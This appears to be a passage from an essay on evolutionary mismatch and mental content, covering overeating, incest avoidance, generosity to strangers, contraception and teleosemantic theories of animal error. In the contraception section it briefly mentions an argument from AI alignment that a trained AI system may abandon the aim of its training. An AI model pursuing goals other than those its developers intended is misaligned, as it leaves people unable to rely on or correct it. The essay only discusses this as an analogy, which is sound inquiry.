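Features of food other than sugar can also cause overeating. Kevin Hall and colleagues (2019) had 20 adults live in a research hospital and eat as much as they liked, for two weeks on ultra-processed food and two weeks on minimally processed food. The meals offered on both diets contained the same amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and energy. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate faster, consumed about 500 more kilocalories a day and gained 0.9 kilograms. They lost 0.9 kilograms on the other diet. Samuel Dicken and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of food for eight weeks each, using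 diets that followed British healthy-eating advice. Their 55 participants lost weight on both diets, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

Trends over time also suggest that a taste for sugar explains only part of the rise in obesity. According to dietary surveys, Americans' intake of added sugar fell by nearly a quarter between 1999 and 2008, yet obesity kept rising during those years and afterwards. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because people under-report what they eat. Amanda McGrosky and colleagues (2025) compared 4,213 adults from 34 populations, ranging from foragers to office workers. They estimated that eating more contributes about ten times as much as using less energy to the higher levels of obesity in richer countries. People in populations that ate more ultra-processed food also tended to have more body fat.

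Ancestral people did encounter concentrated sugar, in the form of honey. Honey is about 80 per cent sugar, and the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, rank it as their favourite food, but they have to find it, climb for it and risk being stung. The liking for sweetness therefore explains well why people enjoy sugary food, and it explains part of the weight they gain from it. A full explanation of obesity must also include cheap food that is easy to eat quickly.

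### Growing up together

Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection should favour people who avoid having children with their siblings. It should also favour people who help their siblings, because siblings share many of their genes. But nobody can sense relatedness directly. In 1891, the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other.

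Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) point out in *The architecture of human kin detection* that a child could not learn which cues predict relatedness without already knowing who its relatives are, so selection must have supplied at least some of the cues. They propose two such cues. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not alive when its mother nursed the older one, so it has to rely on how long the two live together.

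Lieberman and colleagues tested this with questionnaires, mostly completed by students. They measured altruism by asking how many favours people had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney. They also asked how disgusted people would be by sexual contact with the sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between a brother and sister they did not know. The table shows how each response correlated with the number of years the siblings had lived together.

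| Response | People who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby | People who had |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, by ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Time together mattered only when the better cue was missing. People without that cue had to live with a sibling for about 14 to 18 years to show as much altruism and aversion as people who had it. Years spent with a sibling did not predict how generous people said they were in general, so a happy or traditional family does not easily explain the pattern. Moral opposition to incest also rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling, but not with a same-sex one.

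Stepsiblings and adopted siblings make it possible to test whether time together acts as a kinship cue even between people who are not related by blood. Among people who knew that an older sibling was not a blood relative, more time together was still associated with more altruism (a correlation of 0.38) and, in men, with more disgust (0.47). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that the cue prevails over conscious belief. But these results come from only 22 and 16 pairs of siblings, respectively, and neither would be statistically significant by the usual standard in a two-sided test. Stepsiblings who live together longer may also do each other more favours because they know each other better. In the larger sample of younger siblings, beliefs about kinship predicted altruism better than time together did, although time together was the better predictor of sexual aversion.

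Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, surveyed 196 people who had grown up in contact with full, half or stepsiblings. Closer relatives generally got on better, but living together mattered more than relatedness.

### Child brides in Taiwan

Many families in Taiwan used to adopt a girl, often as a baby, and raise her as a future wife for their son. In the more common form of arranged marriage, the couple usually met for the first time on their wedding day. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf, in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, used household registers kept under Japanese colonial rule to compare the two. Women adopted early had 40 per cent fewer children than women who married strangers, and were three times as likely to divorce. Both differences are smaller when the comparison includes girls adopted later. Shor and Simchai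 (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, report Wolf's overall finding that marriages between strangers produced 25 per cent more children, while marriages to adopted girls had a divorce rate 2.5 times as high.

The effect depended on how old the couple were when they met. Wives adopted before their first birthday had 185 births per 1,000 years of marriage, those adopted at three had 229, and those adopted at ten had 265. If the wife was adopted as a baby, it made little difference whether her future husband was then a newborn or a boy of seven. Wolf concludes that the age of the younger partner when the two first meet matters most.

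*The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) reviews other explanations that critics have offered. Families often treated adopted girls harshly and favoured their sons, so the girls may have resented their future husbands. Neighbours looked down on these marriages. Some couples may have grown up believing they were brother and sister, so marrying would have felt like breaking the incest taboo. Low status should have affected these marriages equally whatever the girl's age at adoption, but girls who spent more years in the household could have been more resentful.

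Wolf's tables allow a partial check on the resentment explanation, because some families adopted a girl before they had a son. Wives adopted at three or four into such families had about 177 births per 1,000 years of marriage, compared with 233 for other wives adopted at the same ages. The husbands in the first group had known their wives since birth, so we would expect this difference if early contact reduces attraction. But the wives in the first group were also older than their husbands and may have married later, when they were less fertile, which could also explain the difference.

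### Peers in the kibbutzim

Until the early 1980s, most Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements) raised children of the same age together in a separate house, where they ate, bathed and slept. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people raised in kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* (Luo, 2011) reports that in eight of those, the couple had joined the same group only after the age of six.

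A peer group contained only a few of the people whom someone could marry. When John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985, he found that 14 marriages within peer groups was close to what chance would produce. Shepher believed that parents would have welcomed such marriages, but most of the other studies Shor reviews describe strong disapproval of romance within the group.

Shor and Simchai asked people about their feelings instead. In 60 interviews, more than half of those raised in kibbutzim recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and almost none recalled aversion. They did not ask how attracted people were to those outside the group, so their results cannot rule out that growing up together weakened attraction.

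Shor describes a survey by Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) of 49 people raised in kibbutzim. Men who had lived longer with a female peer found the idea of sex with her less appealing, as Westermarck would predict, but women showed the opposite pattern. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), participants gave sex between siblings an average of 3.8 and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.9, even though children in kibbutzim spent more time with their peers than with their siblings. The maternal cue, seeing one's mother care for a new baby, might explain some of the difference, but siblings in separate children's houses probably saw little of this. The incest taboo therefore seems to have had a strong effect of its own.

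Overall, the evidence supports reduced attraction rather than reliable disgust, and even reduced attraction does not protect everyone. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* notes that siblings commit sexual abuse within families more often than fathers or stepfathers do.

The false cue does more harm when people lack alternatives. A young adult from a kibbutz who avoided a few classmates lost little, because he or she could marry someone else. The Taiwanese couples could not easily choose other partners, and they had fewer children.

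### Generosity to strangers

In a dictator game, an experimenter gives one person money to keep or share with an anonymous stranger, who can do nothing in return. Christoph Engel (2011) combined the results of more than 100 such experiments and found that people gave away 28 per cent on average, though about a third gave nothing.

One explanation for generosity towards strangers is that ancestral people lived in small groups and nearly always met again, so generosity brought them favours in return and a good reputation. People today would then be following the same habit even when it brings them nothing. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, who reject this explanation, call it the "big mistake" hypothesis.

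Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich (2003) dispute the idea that people cooperate in one-off meetings because their ancestors rarely met strangers. They argue that foragers did meet strangers, sometimes dangerous ones, and would have benefited from treating them differently from neighbours. People in experiments also cooperate more when they know they will meet again, so they can tell one-off meetings from repeated ones. This is a good argument against the claim that people cannot recognise a one-off meeting, but a weaker one against the claim that they recognise it and don't fully adjust their behaviour.

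Small societies vary in how generous they are. Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran a game in 15 small-scale societies in which one person offered another a share of a sum of money, and the second person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. In later work, people who bought more of their food in markets made larger offers, which suggests that norms for dealing with strangers develop along with trade.

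Boyd, Richerson and others explain generosity by competition between groups. Suppose one group of 100 people has 80 generous members and another has 20. Generosity lowers a person's own number of offspring by 0.1, but everyone has more offspring in a more generous group:

offspring per person = 1 + generous share of the group − 0.1 if the person is generous.

In the next generation, the generous share falls in both groups, from 80 to 79 per cent in the first and from 20 to 19 per cent in the second. But the first group grows faster, so the generous share of the whole population rises from 50 to 54 per cent. If both groups had started with 50 generous members, the overall share would have fallen to 48 per cent. Group selection therefore depends on lasting differences between groups, which migration and intermarriage tend to remove.

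Culture can preserve differences between groups better than genes can, because newcomers often adopt local norms. Adrian Bell and colleagues (2009) estimated that neighbouring populations differ more than ten times as much in culture as in genes. This makes cultural group selection more plausible, but does not show that such selection produced generosity. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) found that cooperation varied widely among 16 villages of one Indian people, the Pahari Korwa, so differences between societies in economic games may partly reflect local conditions rather than shared norms.

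Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation of why people are generous in one-off meetings that needs neither group selection nor a change in the environment. Their explanation is a form of error management. People who meet can seldom be sure that they will never meet again, and mistaking a lasting relationship for a one-off meeting can do far more harm than the opposite error.

Suppose helping someone takes 1 unit from you and gives them 3. The other person helps at the first meeting and then copies what you did last time. Over ten meetings, two people who always help each gain 20 units. If you refuse from the start, you gain only 3, from the first favour. In a one-off meeting, refusing brings you 3 and helping brings you 2. Refusing someone you will meet again therefore loses you 17 units, while helping someone you won't meet again loses you 1, so helping is the better choice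 whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds one in 18. If half of all strangers never help anyone, and you stop helping them after the first meeting, the break-even chance rises only to one in nine.

Delton and colleagues simulated evolving populations of agents that received an imperfect cue to whether a meeting was one-off. In one version, selection acted on how often agents cooperated given what they believed. In another, it acted on how much evidence they needed before treating a meeting as one-off. In both, agents evolved to cooperate in many meetings that the evidence suggested were one-off, even when one-off meetings were common. On this account, someone who gives to a stranger is treating a one-off meeting as if it might be repeated, an error that our ancestors also made.

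Jaroslaw Zimmermann and Charles Efferson (2017) argue that such behaviour in the model is what an unbiased reasoner would choose, and that it is fragile. The model explains giving under uncertainty more readily than giving in a laboratory, where the experimenter promises anonymity. To explain laboratory giving, we also have to assume that people do not fully believe the promise or that their feelings do not fully respond to it.

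In early experiments that supported that addition, people seemed to give more when a picture of eyes was in view, as if they were responding to a false cue of being watched. But Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined the available studies and found no reliable increase in generosity. Of the three cases, this one therefore has the least support as an example of a misapplied instinct.

### Does contraception defeat what selection favoured?

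Contraception seems to be the clearest human example of mismatch, since it lets people satisfy a desire for sex without having children. Kaj Sotala argues that people still mostly pursue what selection favoured. He was writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Others had used contraception in that field as a warning that a trained system may abandon the aim of its training.

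Sotala argues that selection favours different traits in different environments. It favoured dark moths when soot darkened English trees, and pale ones when the air cleared. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but it is not a trait that selection could have given the moths as a goal. In people, selection favoured desires for sex, for the survival of one's children and for other things that compete with both.

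The desire for sex was never enough on its own to produce surviving children, because a baby dies without years of care. Sotala points out that some foragers limited their families by infanticide or neglect, and that family size has long varied with how useful or burdensome children were. He infers that people evolved to weigh children against other aims and still do. Most people still have children or want them. In Michigan, Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) found that about 22 per cent of adults neither had nor wanted children.

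A critic of Sotala's argument replied that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because it comes after a dangerous pregnancy that uses a lot of energy. The critic added that men could father hundreds of children through sperm banks with little effort, yet hardly any try. Sotala answered that sperm banks didn't exist in the past, so selection never favoured a desire to use them.

That answer is right, but it supports the critic's point as well as Sotala's. Selection gave people desires that used to lead to descendants, and people still have those desires even though they now lead to descendants less reliably. Sotala also suggests that contraception may have brought family sizes closer to those of foragers, but the figures don't fit this well. Women among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa with fairly low fertility, had 4.7 children on average, whereas South Korea's fertility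 rate in 2023 was 0.72 children per woman.

Having fewer children could still leave people with more descendants in the long run, for example if better-educated children had more children of their own. Anna Goodman and colleagues (2012) tested this with records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Children from smaller families did better at school and earned more, but, at least in this population, people who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren.

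### When is mismatch more than a plausible story?

A mismatch explanation claims that a behaviour helped in a past environment and does harm in the present one. Evidence of harm today supports only the second claim, so there should also be some independent reason to think the behaviour used to help. The loss of sweet taste in meat-eating mammals is one such reason, because it links the taste to diet without relying on evidence about obesity.

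The best way to test whether a changed environment is causing harm is to restore the old condition and see whether the harm shrinks. Short sight has become much more common where children spend most of the day indoors, and one explanation is that the growing eye needs bright daylight to develop normally. Mingguang He and colleagues (2015) added 40 minutes of outdoor activity to the school day at six schools in Guangzhou and compared them with six others. After three years, 30 per cent of the children at the schools with extra outdoor time had become short-sighted, against 40 per cent at the others. The result shows that time outdoors matters, although it does not establish how the eye evolved.

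When experiments are impossible, a mismatch explanation should predict details that rival explanations do not. Wolf's finding about the younger partner's age is useful because a general dislike of arranged marriage would not predict it.

An evolutionary explanation has not been tested if it could be adjusted to fit any outcome. If people gave strangers nothing, for example, someone could say that strangers used to be dangerous. Working out what an explanation predicts can reveal problems with it, as happened with the "thrifty gene" hypothesis. James Neel proposed in 1962 that famines favoured genes for storing fat, and that these genes now cause diabetes and obesity. John Speakman objected that if famine had favoured such genes strongly for long enough, nearly everyone should carry them, yet many people stay lean even where food is abundant. He proposed that genes for fatness instead spread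 by genetic drift after our ancestors became less vulnerable to predators. Both hypotheses explain obesity by past conditions that differ from today's, so the existence of obesity is not evidence for one over the other.

### Does a rule's past usefulness excuse its present errors?

Even strong evidence that a mismatch explains an error doesn't settle whether the person who makes it is being rational. In *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue that some defenders of human reasoning confuse two questions: whether a rule was a good one for selection to build in, and whether a person has good reasons to follow it now.

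Boudry and colleagues' main example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette number is more likely to come up because it has not done so for a while. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this is seldom a fallacy outside casinos, because many natural events do become more likely the longer they have been absent, as sunshine may after several days of rain. Boudry and colleagues accept that this may explain the habit, but an experienced gambler has every reason to know that past spins do not affect the next one. Other gamblers feel the same temptation and resist it, which shows that a better response is available. Someone who had no way to inspect an unfamiliar machine, however, could reasonably expect a pattern.

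The same reasoning applies to caution. Someone who accurately judges a crash to be unlikely can still be rational to fasten a seat belt. But avoiding black cats in the belief that they bring bad luck is irrational, because the belief is false, even if selection favoured a readiness to see causes everywhere.

Boudry and colleagues do accept another defence, that the supposed error was never an error. In some experiments, doctors seem to ignore how rare a disease is when they interpret a test result. But real patients usually see a doctor because they have symptoms, so the rate in the general population may not apply to them. When researchers made clear that they had picked the cases at random, people took the rate into account. This defence depends on what the doctors had reason to think, not on evolution.

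Part of the dispute is about what "rational" means. Todd and Gigerenzer call a rule "ecologically rational" if it fits its environment, so a rule can be rational even if its user has no idea why it works. Boudry and colleagues reserve "rational" for people who have some grasp of their aims and reasons. By their standard, a fielder who catches a ball by unknowingly keeping it at a constant angle of view is neither rational nor irrational.

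Many of the human cases in this section resemble the fielder more than the gambler. A man who feels disgust at the thought of sex with his adoptive sister may know that they are not related, so he has no false belief. Someone who enjoys a sugary drink need not be wrong about what is in it. People may be irrational, however, when they act on such feelings against their own aims despite having the knowledge and ability to do otherwise.

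## Is a deceived animal mistaken, and about what?

We can ask a gambler what he expects from the next spin of the wheel, and so learn what he is wrong about, but we can't ask a bat. When a bat hears the echo of a smooth metal plate, some state of its brain sets off the movements of drinking. If that state means "water here", the bat is mistaken, but if it means "smooth surface here", the bat is right and is only unlucky that the surface isn't water.

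The content of a mental state is what the state is about. Teleosemantic theories explain content by natural selection, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* traces them back to the idea of biological function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured hearts for pumping, and a diseased heart keeps that function even when it cannot perform it. In the same way, a state in a bat's brain might have the function of signalling water and fail to perform it over a metal plate, which would be a mistake. Without functions, it is hard to explain how mistakes are possible. If a state simply represented whatever caused it, a state caused by both water and metal plates would mean "water or metal plate", and the bat would not be mistaken over a plate.

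The bats' history fits both readings. Nearly every smooth surface their ancestors met was water, so each successful drink was also a successful response to a smooth surface.

### Bacteria that follow a magnet

The American philosopher Fred Dretske raised this problem in his essay *Misrepresentation* (1986), using the example of bacteria whose chains of tiny magnetic crystals line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards to the north, so bacteria that swim north also swim down, away from oxygen that would harm them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards, where the oxygen kills them. If the magnets' function is only to show the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it perfectly, even though this looks like a natural case of error.

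In Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. It indicates something only if, in the right background conditions, that thing is certain to be there whenever the state occurs. The bacteria's magnets could indicate the way to low oxygen only by indicating the direction of the magnetic field, so they were selected for indicating both.

Dretske's solution in 1986 was that a state has definite content only if the animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing. A dog might learn to expect dinner from the smell of meat, then from the sound of a tin opener, then from footsteps. The dog could always learn another sign, so its expectation seems to be about dinner rather than any particular list of signs. Barry Loewer objected that the animal stops learning signs when it dies, so the list is eventually complete. The learning requirement also seems to rule out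 mistakes in inborn perception, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition.

By the 1986 test, the bats' state has no definite content. The young bats tried to drink from a smooth plate without having learned any sign of water. Adult bats also made some use of sight, but using a short, fixed list of cues is not enough to pass the test.

Real magnetic bacteria are more complicated than Dretske's example. Simmons (2006), in *South-Seeking Magnetotactic Bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere*, reported south-seeking bacteria living alongside north-seeking ones in a Massachusetts salt pond. In laboratory tests, more than 90 per cent of one abundant kind swam south, as did nearly all of another. Biologists had previously thought that more than 99 per cent of magnetic bacteria in the northern hemisphere with a preferred direction swam north to escape oxygen.

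Swimming south should have taken these bacteria up towards the oxygen, yet they were living at depths with little oxygen. Simmons and her colleagues suggest that the laboratory test may be misleading because it exposes the bacteria to as much oxygen as there is in air. The bacteria rarely if ever encounter that much in the pond, so they may swim differently there.

Magnetic bacteria also sense oxygen itself. *Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria* describes a type that keeps swimming down along the field while oxygen is above a certain level. The field sets the line these bacteria swim along, and oxygen helps determine which way they go.

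The preferred direction still matters. Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, grew one species in tubes with more oxygen at the top and a magnetic field pointing either up or down. After about ten generations, most of the bacteria in each tube preferred the direction that led to less oxygen. Weigel and Pfeiffer then tested how well bacteria gathered at their preferred oxygen level. When the field pointed the wrong way for them, the densest part of the gathering was 70 to 75 per cent weaker than for bacteria suited to that field. A mutant strain without magnets did not show this difference. Dretske was therefore right that selection can set the direction of swimming, but wrong to treat the magnet as the bacteria's only guide. His puzzle remains despite this correction, because it also applies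 to the bats.

### Can selection tell water from smoothness?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the puzzle to object to teleosemantics in *A Theory of Content* (1990). A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. If all such things in its habitat were flies, snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally useful. Fodor argued that when two properties always occur together, selection cannot favour responding to one over the other. We could then describe the frog's function either way, and nothing in nature would settle what the frog's state is about.

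The usual reply relies on a distinction that Elliott Sober drew in *The Nature of Selection* (1984). His example is a toy that lets small balls drop through its holes and holds back large ones. All the small balls happen to be green, so only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. Two properties can always occur together and still differ in what they cause. A smooth pond also reflects the stars, but the reflection neither produced the echo nor kept any bat alive, so selection did not favour the drinking response because of it.

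Sober's distinction does not settle the question about water and smoothness, because both played a causal role. Smoothness produced the echo that triggered the drinking, and water kept the bat alive. The philosopher Karen Neander made the general point with an imagined gene in antelopes. The gene changes the shape of their haemoglobin, so their blood takes up more oxygen and they can live on higher ground, where the grazing is better. Selection favoured the gene for every step in this chain. Fodor was wrong that selection cannot distinguish between properties that occur together, but a theory of content still has to explain which step matters and why.

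### What the drinker needed and what the ears detect

In Ruth Millikan's account, first set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a signal's meaning depends on whatever uses the signal. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap means danger, even if many slaps are false alarms. In the frog, the systems that catch and digest prey use the signal. These systems helped ancestral frogs only when there was food, so the signal means "frog food", not "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". In the bat, the signal starts the drinking movements, which helped only when there was water, so the signal means water and the bat over the plate is mistaken.

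One objection is that this makes the content of a signal far too specific. Catching a fly helped a frog only if the fly carried no dangerous infection and no crow was waiting nearby, so the frog's signal would have to mean "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes picked up something that carried information about infections or crows, and they do not. The bat's echo does carry information about water, since the two went together in nature. This reply works, but it makes content depend on what the senses can detect as well as on what the user needed.

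Paul Pietroski raised a different objection in 1992 with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. A mutation allows some kimu to see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things cause in a kimu means something like "fewer snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks it is more natural to say that the kimu sees red. Millikan accepts the consequence, arguing that what causes a state need not be what the state represents.

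Neander's own theory gives the answer Pietroski wanted. She holds that a sensory state represents what selection shaped the sensory system to respond to, and a system can respond only to what affects it. The kimu's eyes respond to red, not to the absence of snorfs. A frog's eyes respond to something small, dark and moving, whether or not it is nutritious. A bat's hearing responds to a smooth, level surface, so the bat over the plate has perceived its surroundings correctly. Perception can still go wrong, as when a frog with certain kinds of brain damage tries to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. A bat with damaged hearing might also mistake gravel for something smooth.

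Neander also has to explain why the bat's state is about the surface rather than the echo, since its ears respond to both. She answers that the bat responds to the echo as a means of responding to the surface, not the other way round. She also argues that her theory fits the science of perception, which explains how the brain represents visible features before explaining how it represents hidden ones.

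No experiment on bats seems able to decide between Millikan and Neander, because they agree about what triggers the response and why it used to help. They could also both be right, about different states. A bat's hearing might correctly represent a smooth surface while a later state, which controls drinking, wrongly represents water. The free bats in Italy give this some support, since they stopped trying to drink from the Perspex although its echo stayed the same. Something other than their detection of smoothness must have changed, but it may have been only their readiness to drink. David Papineau, another defender of teleosemantics, thinks the content of such states may be indefinite in animals without separate beliefs and desires.

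### Twin Earth and a coin machine in Panama

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before modern chemistry, someone on Earth and an exact counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same things going on in their heads when they said "water". Putnam argued that they would still have been talking about different liquids, so what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. In four experiments, however, Tobia and colleagues found that people tend to say that XYZ is water in one sense but not truly water in another.

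According to teleosemantics, what a mental state represents depends on evolutionary history as well as surroundings. Two bats with identical brains could be in states with different contents if their ancestors had drunk different liquids. But unlike the metal plate, the XYZ on Twin Earth quenches thirst. If a bat from Earth drank XYZ, its state would be false if it meant "H₂O" and true if it meant "liquid that replaces lost water". What its ancestors drank fitted both descriptions, so we again have to choose between the readings, even if we accept Millikan's theory.

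Daniel Dennett gave a more everyday version in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987). A drinks machine built for the United States goes into a certain internal state when it receives a quarter. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight can put it into the same state, and we would call that an error. If someone then moves the machine to Panama, it cannot distinguish the local quarter-balboa coins from American quarters. At first, it seems to mistake balboas for quarters. But once people keep the machine there because it accepts balboas, accepting them becomes its function and an American quarter becomes the wrong coin, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

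Dennett concludes that there is no deeper fact about what the machine's state means, beyond the most sensible interpretation of what the machine is for. He thinks the same is true of animals and people. The example shows that a state's meaning can change while its mechanism stays the same, perhaps at no exact moment. But this doesn't show that a state never has a definite meaning. Most people are clearly either children or adults, even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. Similarly, the machine had one clear job before the move and has another after ten years in Panama.

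A metal plate cannot give the bat's drinking response a new function in this way, because trying to drink from metal never helps a bat. XYZ could do so if bats lived on Twin Earth for thousands of generations, because it would then be the reason the response survived.

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined lightning assembling an exact copy of him in a swamp by chance. Teleosemantics implies that this "Swampman" would have no beliefs because it has no history, though Davidson's friends would notice no difference. Sebastián (2016), in *Functions and mental representation*, describes a version compatible with the laws of nature, in which a computer picks the letters of a genome at random and a laboratory builds the DNA and puts it into a cell. Nearly every attempt would fail, but by luck one could grow into a person able to earn a doctorate. Sebastián concludes that representation should not depend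 on natural selection. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that first impressions may mislead us about what representation is, just as they would mislead us about XYZ. If they are right, a bat assembled by chance would swoop at the plate like any other bat, but would be neither right nor wrong about it.

### Can an animal be wrong every time?

All these theories allow for occasional mistakes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asked whether they also allow a state to be wrong in the same way every time. Her main example is colour. Perhaps objects only reflect different mixtures of light, and nothing is really coloured. Ripe tomatoes would still reliably look red, which would help people find them, but the experience would always be false. Teleosemantics seems to rule this out. The experience would represent whatever shared feature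 of ripe tomatoes made it useful, so it would be true.

Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that the theory allows for a lot of regular error. Hairs at the rear of a cockroach detect sudden air movements and make it run. The state that triggers this means "predator", but most of the time there is probably no predator. Mendelovici accepted that such cases don't count, and changed her definition to require that the state be false on every occasion.

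Artiga also considers a toad that grows up in a laboratory, where every moving thing it snaps at is a food pellet. The toad is wrong all its life if its state means "fly", but right every time if the state means "food", as Millikan would say. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, answers that errors caused by a changed environment tend not to last. If responding to the new thing is useful, selection will preserve the response for that reason, and the state will come to represent the new thing correctly, as with the coin machine in Panama.

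The bat's case is different because the plate is useless to it. If the content is "water", the bat's response to the plate will remain an error however long it persists. Selection could remove the response, or the population could die out, but the content could not become "plate", because plates would never explain why the response survived. Mendelovici's argument that such errors are unstable therefore applies to useful lookalikes but not to traps.

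Artiga concedes that, under teleosemantics, a state cannot represent one property if selection favoured the state because of another. He sees no problem in this, since it only restates the theory. He adds that scientists also infer from an evolved response what must have existed in the past. Some researchers doubt that people evolved a fear of spiders, for example, because so few kinds of spider are poisonous.

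Artiga is right that a theory can't be refuted merely by describing something it excludes. But Mendelovici objects that whether tomatoes are red should not follow so easily from a theory of content. Her objection is strongest for human experience, where we seem to know what redness looks like before we have any theory about it. It is much weaker for toads, because we have no such knowledge of what a toad's state represents.

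### Useful perception and true perception

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that perception is mistaken about much more than colour. In *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2015), Hoffman, Singh and Prakash compare perception to a computer desktop, where a blue, rectangular icon can stand for a file that is neither blue nor rectangular. The icon is useful because it hides how the computer works. They argue that selection likewise favours perceptions that guide useful action, whether or not they resemble the world, and that even objects in space and time may be such icons.

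Their argument relies partly on a theorem in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), by Prakash and colleagues. It compares two strategies. "Truth" works out the likeliest state of the world and acts as if that were certain. "Fitness" averages the payoff over all the possible states. If an animal can have n different perceptions, the probability that Fitness does strictly better, over all possible ways of assigning payoffs, is at least

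(n − 3)/(n − 1).

This is 50 per cent for five perceptions and 98 per cent for 100.

Suppose one pool has a 60 per cent chance of being clean, which would gain an animal 10 units, and a 40 per cent chance of being poisonous, which would lose it 20. Another pool is certain to be muddy and is worth 4. An animal following Truth treats the first pool as clean and drinks there, for an average loss of 2 units, while one following Fitness chooses the muddy pool. Truth loses here because it ignores a risk, not because it perceives accurately. An animal that judged the probabilities correctly and weighed them by the payoffs, as in the threshold rule, would also choose the muddy pool. The theorem also counts every possible assignment of payoffs, including many in which slightly different amounts of water have very different values. Real environments are rarely like that.

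In *Flexible Goals Require That Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Marlene Berke and colleagues reply that real animals have many goals. A person may want a stick for a fire at one moment and for self-defence the next, but the stick doesn't look different when the goal changes. In their simulations, perception became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased.

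An invented example shows why. An animal drinks from pools and wades across them. The shallowest pools are too dirty to drink from, and the deepest contain crocodiles.

| Depth of pool | Good for drinking? | Good for wading? |
|---|---|---|
| Very shallow | No | Yes |
| Shallow | Yes | Yes |
| Deep | Yes | No |
| Very deep | No | No |

An animal that only drinks needs just two perceptions, "good" and "bad". It can perceive the shallowest and deepest pools as the same, so it can't tell which is deeper. An animal that also wades needs a different perception for each depth, because no two rows of the table are alike. Selection still favours only usefulness, but a useful system now distinguishes all four depths. This assumes that perception stays the same when goals change; if it could change with the goal, two perceptions at a time would be enough.

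The reply shows that selection can favour perceptions that preserve real differences, but it does not show that depth as we experience it resembles depth in the world, a resemblance Hoffman also doubts. Having many goals also does not protect an animal from every lookalike. Bats use smooth water for hunting as well as drinking, but neither use required their ancestors to tell a pond from a sheet of metal.
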